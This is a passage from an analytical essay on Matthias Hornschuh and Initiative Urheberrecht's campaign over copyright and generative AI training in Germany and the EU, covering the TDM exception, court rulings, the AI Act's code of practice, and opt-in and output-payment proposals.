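In December 2024 Hornschuh published an essay in Initiative Urheberrecht's *IU Mag #9* with almost the same title, but with "identity" in place of "intelligence". This time he wrote more about society than about the artist's craft. He argued that societies would need something like an emergency brake on AI, because technology was growing exponentially while cultures need time to discuss new norms. The brake would have to work worldwide, because copyright and data protection stop at borders and the leading companies are American and Asian.

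He called the halt a thought experiment, not a proposal, and conceded that it sounded naive. When he asked what to do, his own answer was "Ich weiß es nicht" (I don't know). He granted that some people benefit from the technology, but feared that everyone would lose civil rights, cultural diversity and democracy because of it.

Artists were more mixed in their use of AI than the essay suggests. In the same issue, Karin Lingl reported on an online survey of 3,072 visual artists. Her foundation, Stiftung Kunstfonds, had commissioned it with the IU. Some 42 percent already used AI, and two thirds planned to use it as an assistant. Half thought the risks outweighed the opportunities, while 9 percent thought the opposite. They largely agreed with Hornschuh's main demands: 87 percent wanted companies to ask before training on their works, and 91 percent wanted payment.

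### Is training a form of data mining?

In 2023 the IU had argued, without much support, that the TDM exception probably did not cover generative AI. It then commissioned a 171-page study from Tim W. Dornis, a law professor in Hannover, and Sebastian Stober, the AI researcher who had spoken at its Berlin event in 2023. They presented it at the European Parliament on 5 September 2024. Hornschuh gave the closing speech, which he published as *Snake Oil Regulation* (2024).

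Dornis and Stober start from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts. A conventional data-mining program processes what they call semantic information. It might extract the dates and locations of river floods from thousands of news reports, a task for which the reporters' wording doesn't matter. A language model learns from the choice and order of words, which they call syntactic information and which copyright protects. They also see a difference in purpose, since mining is meant to produce new knowledge while a generative model produces material similar to its training data.

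They find copying at three points. Developers copy works when they collect the data, the trained model contains some works in whole or in part, and users can get further copies from it. If a model contains protected works, offering it to users in Europe may count as making those works available to the public there. European law would then apply even if all the training took place in California.

Dornis and Stober acknowledged that they were challenging the prevailing legal opinion in Europe. That opinion rests on the wording of section 44b, which covers the search for patterns in works and doesn't distinguish between patterns in facts and patterns in sentences. The AI Act also requires model providers to respect opt-outs under the 2019 directive, a requirement that would make little sense if the exception never applied to training. This is strong evidence that lawmakers in 2024 assumed the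 exception could apply to training, but it doesn't settle what the 2019 directive means.

Courts have partly supported Hornschuh's side. GEMA, on whose supervisory board he sits, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the TDM exception did not cover them, much as Dornis and Stober had argued. But the judges accepted that the exception can cover copies made to prepare training data, so they did not declare all unlicensed training illegal. GEMA also sued Suno, whose system generates complete songs. In Hamburg the photographer Robert Kneschke lost his case, and then his appeal, against LAION, a non-profit organisation that had copied one of his pictures while compiling a huge dataset for AI training. The EU Court of Justice,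 whose reading of the directive binds national courts, has yet to decide a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot.

### The AI Act and its code

The AI Act has no rule on whether training needs a licence. In *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht*, Hugenholtz (2026) identifies only one rule in the Act that deals directly with copyright. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes recognising opt-outs. Another rule requires them to publish a summary of their training material. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and neither creates a right to payment.

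The voluntary GPAI Code of July 2025 turns the first duty into practical commitments. Companies that sign it promise, among other things, to obey robots.txt, leave paywalls intact, exclude known piracy sites, reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and name a contact for complaints.

Hornschuh himself criticizes the Act as a whole. In the Initiative Urheberrecht magazine, he wrote that even with the Act, Europe was dealing with generative AI only superficially. He also thought that large technology companies booked fines as an investment and so were not deterred by them. In his book *Wir geben uns auf* (2025) ("We Are Giving Ourselves Up"), he writes that the Act came to cover generative AI by chance, because lawmakers already had a draft on AI products and used it to cover generative AI too.

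The detailed objections to the code came from the IU collectively. In a first assessment that July, Initiative Urheberrecht (2025) complained that the code spreads responsibility along the chain of companies that build and adapt a model, so that each can shift it to the next. It also objected that rightholders get no enforceable right to information and that a provider can ignore a message to its complaints contact without consequences. It criticised how the Commission had filled the leading positions in the drafting process. A wider coalition of authors, publishers and producers accused the Commission of putting AI providers' interests first, according to Techzine's *European creative sector slams AI code of conduct*.

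The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied in a statement to Euronews (2025) that AI providers have to respect rightholders when they mine texts and data, and that the parties can settle infringements privately. He added that the Act "in no way affects existing EU copyright laws". This is legally correct, but it doesn't answer the IU's complaint. Authors can settle an infringement only if they know that a company used their work, and they can seldom learn this from a general summary of the training data.

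The providers, on the other side of the dispute, also objected to the code. Meta refused to sign it. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law and demands that exposed trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe.

### Rules instead of a ban

In May 2025 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, quoted Hornschuh in its business pages. According to the IU's summary of his message in *Die Kreativ- und Medienbranche muss überleben* (2025) ("The Creative and Media Industries Must Survive"), he wanted fair rules for living together and did not want to prevent the technology. In the book he returns to his 2023 traffic comparison and asks for a traffic code instead of a driving ban.

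In the book, Hornschuh argues that AI companies pay for chips, electricity and staff but not for the works they train on, which they say they cannot afford. Yet OpenAI, he writes, can afford more than 50 lawyers to defend itself against copyright suits in the United States. The comparison is effective against the companies' excuse, since nobody else gets a raw material for free because it is expensive, but it does not establish that they owe the money. Hornschuh concedes that lawyers disagree on whether current law permits unlicensed training. He considers it a scandal that politicians and legal scholars focus on the wording of statutes instead of treating the taking of works on this scale as a political problem.

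Some of his supporting facts are wrong. He writes that ChatGPT cost 700,000 dollars a day to run in spring 2025, but that figure is an outside estimate from early 2023. He also writes that a Düsseldorf court let Meta train on its users' data. The court was in Cologne, and the case concerned only what adults had posted publicly.

He makes a more serious mistake when he claims that the technology is stagnating and that only more money and electricity make it look better. In the summer of 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and progress since then has been fast. The claim also weakens his case, because a stagnating technology would threaten composers far less than one that keeps improving.

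Initiative Urheberrecht (IU) celebrated its 25th anniversary in July 2025, and Hornschuh took stock in its *IU Mag #10* (2025) under the title "Kunst braucht keine KI. Doch KI braucht Kunst" ("Art Doesn't Need AI. But AI Needs Art"). He relied on a study for GEMA by the constitutional lawyer Udo Di Fabio, which argued that artistic freedom depends on authors' exclusive right to their works. Authors can only demand payment if they can also refuse permission. Hornschuh warned that if they lose the power to refuse, only the wealthy and those with patrons will be able to create professionally.

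Hornschuh also argued that demand for human work is "100%", because AI companies want everything available online. He expected that demand to last, since models trained on machine-made material get worse. People who call creators enemies of progress commonly assume the opposite, that this demand is disappearing.

Both halves of this argument need qualifying. A company that collects everything because it is free has not shown that it would pay for each item. A single song also adds very little to a model trained on millions, so its composer has little bargaining power. Experiments have confirmed that models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on unfiltered output from earlier models, but developers can largely avoid this by keeping the old human material and selecting the synthetic material carefully. They therefore depend more on the works they already have than on future ones. The argument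 supports collective bargaining, in which GEMA or another society withholds or licenses a whole repertoire.

### The three pillars

The IU's programme is more practical than its spokesperson's essays. It appeared on 23 June 2025 in a paper by the lawyer Sabine Richly, and the IU intends to keep updating it. Richly groups the tasks under three pillars:

- **Regulation.** Lawmakers should clarify that training is not text and data mining. Richly also examines fallback options, such as limiting the exception to scientific research, a legal claim to payment, and a new right in one's own voice and appearance.
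- **Supervision.** The AI Office, the Commission's department for the AI Act, should enforce transparency and make opt-outs work.
- **Enforcement.** Test cases and actions by associations should settle open legal questions, so that individual artists do not have to sue large companies alone.

Hornschuh said the model showed the way to a sovereign digital future for Europe. Richly's paper discusses the difficulties more openly. Some member associations opposed a statutory licence because it would give AI companies legal certainty in return for payments that might not cover the damage. Initiative Urheberrecht reported that collecting societies had begun to offer licences but had not yet had commercial success. VG Bild-Kunst had found no customers for the licence it offered jointly with VG Wort for companies' internal use.

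These failures support the demand for new law, since few companies will buy a licence for something they believe they may use for free. But Richly also reports that specialist publishers sold texts to AI companies without asking their authors or sharing the money with them. A licence market can therefore grow without paying the people the IU represents, unless their contracts or the law entitle them to a share.

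### From consent to output

On 12 February 2026 Hornschuh spoke for the IU in the European Parliament, at a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions. In the speech, published as *Culture Compass for Europe* (2026), he asked the EU to remove the TDM exception and build a licence market for European training data. Such a market would give developers access, keep creative work worthwhile and let authors stay out of training. He also urged the Parliament to support Axel Voss's report on copyright and generative AI. The IU had reservations about the report's first draft, including about a proposal to make rightholders register centrally, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *The Authors´ Rights Initiative on the Voss report* (2025).

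His main theme had become European sovereignty. He argued that companies take European works for free, earn the money elsewhere and sell the products back to Europeans, and he called this "extractivism". He exaggerated in places. He said companies had trained AI on his listeners' medical records and messenger histories, but offered no evidence that they had done so generally. He also claimed that nobody complied with the exception.

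Hornschuh's main demand may conflict with his sovereignty argument. If the EU removed the exception, developers who train in Europe would need licences at once, while American companies could keep training at home. This might handicap the European companies that sovereignty requires. Hornschuh partly anticipated the problem in his closing remarks, saying that future revenue would come from AI output rather than input and that politicians had to secure creators a share.

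Two weeks later the Bundestag's culture committee held an expert discussion on AI and copyright. Richly and Uppenbrink signed the IU's written submission, *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026) ("Guard Rails for Generative AI"). They asked the Bundestag to make prior consent, or opt-in, the rule. They argued that if almost every author would object to training, it is absurd to presume permission and make each of them opt out. An opt-out also works only if authors can reach every copy of a work, including copies on websites they do not control, crawlers recognise the signal, and someone can check that they obeyed it.

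The IU also proposed a rule borrowed from a French Senate bill. If there were signs that a system had used a protected work, such as output that closely resembles it, a court would presume the use unless the provider disproved it. This is sensible because only the provider knows what is in the training data. The IU demanded payment for past training as well, and warned that limitation periods were already running.

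The 2019 directive obliges member states to provide the TDM exception, so the Bundestag can't simply replace it with opt-in. It could require consent only if training falls outside the exception, and the EU Court of Justice has the final say on whether it does. Opt-in would also be difficult in practice. In her *Stellungnahme* for the same discussion, the Berlin law professor Katharina de la Durantaye (2026) pointed out that training requires a very large number of protected works. Companies could hardly negotiate with each author, which is why the IU combined opt-in with collective licences.

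By November 2026 governments had taken up the call for new rules. On 20 November, Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, asked the Commission for a legislative proposal, as Hesse (2026) reported in *KI und Urheberrecht*. At the copyright conference on 9 November, the German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had outlined a model under which AI providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU, whether or not a particular work is recognisable in it. The German government then included the idea in its response to a Commission consultation, according to KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026).

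Payment for output would avoid the problems of proof and of training abroad, because EU law applies to what a system generates in the EU wherever its developer trained it. It also fits Hornschuh's remark in February about where future revenue would arise. But such payment alone would not let authors keep their works out of training, and the IU had told the Bundestag that payment cannot replace consent.
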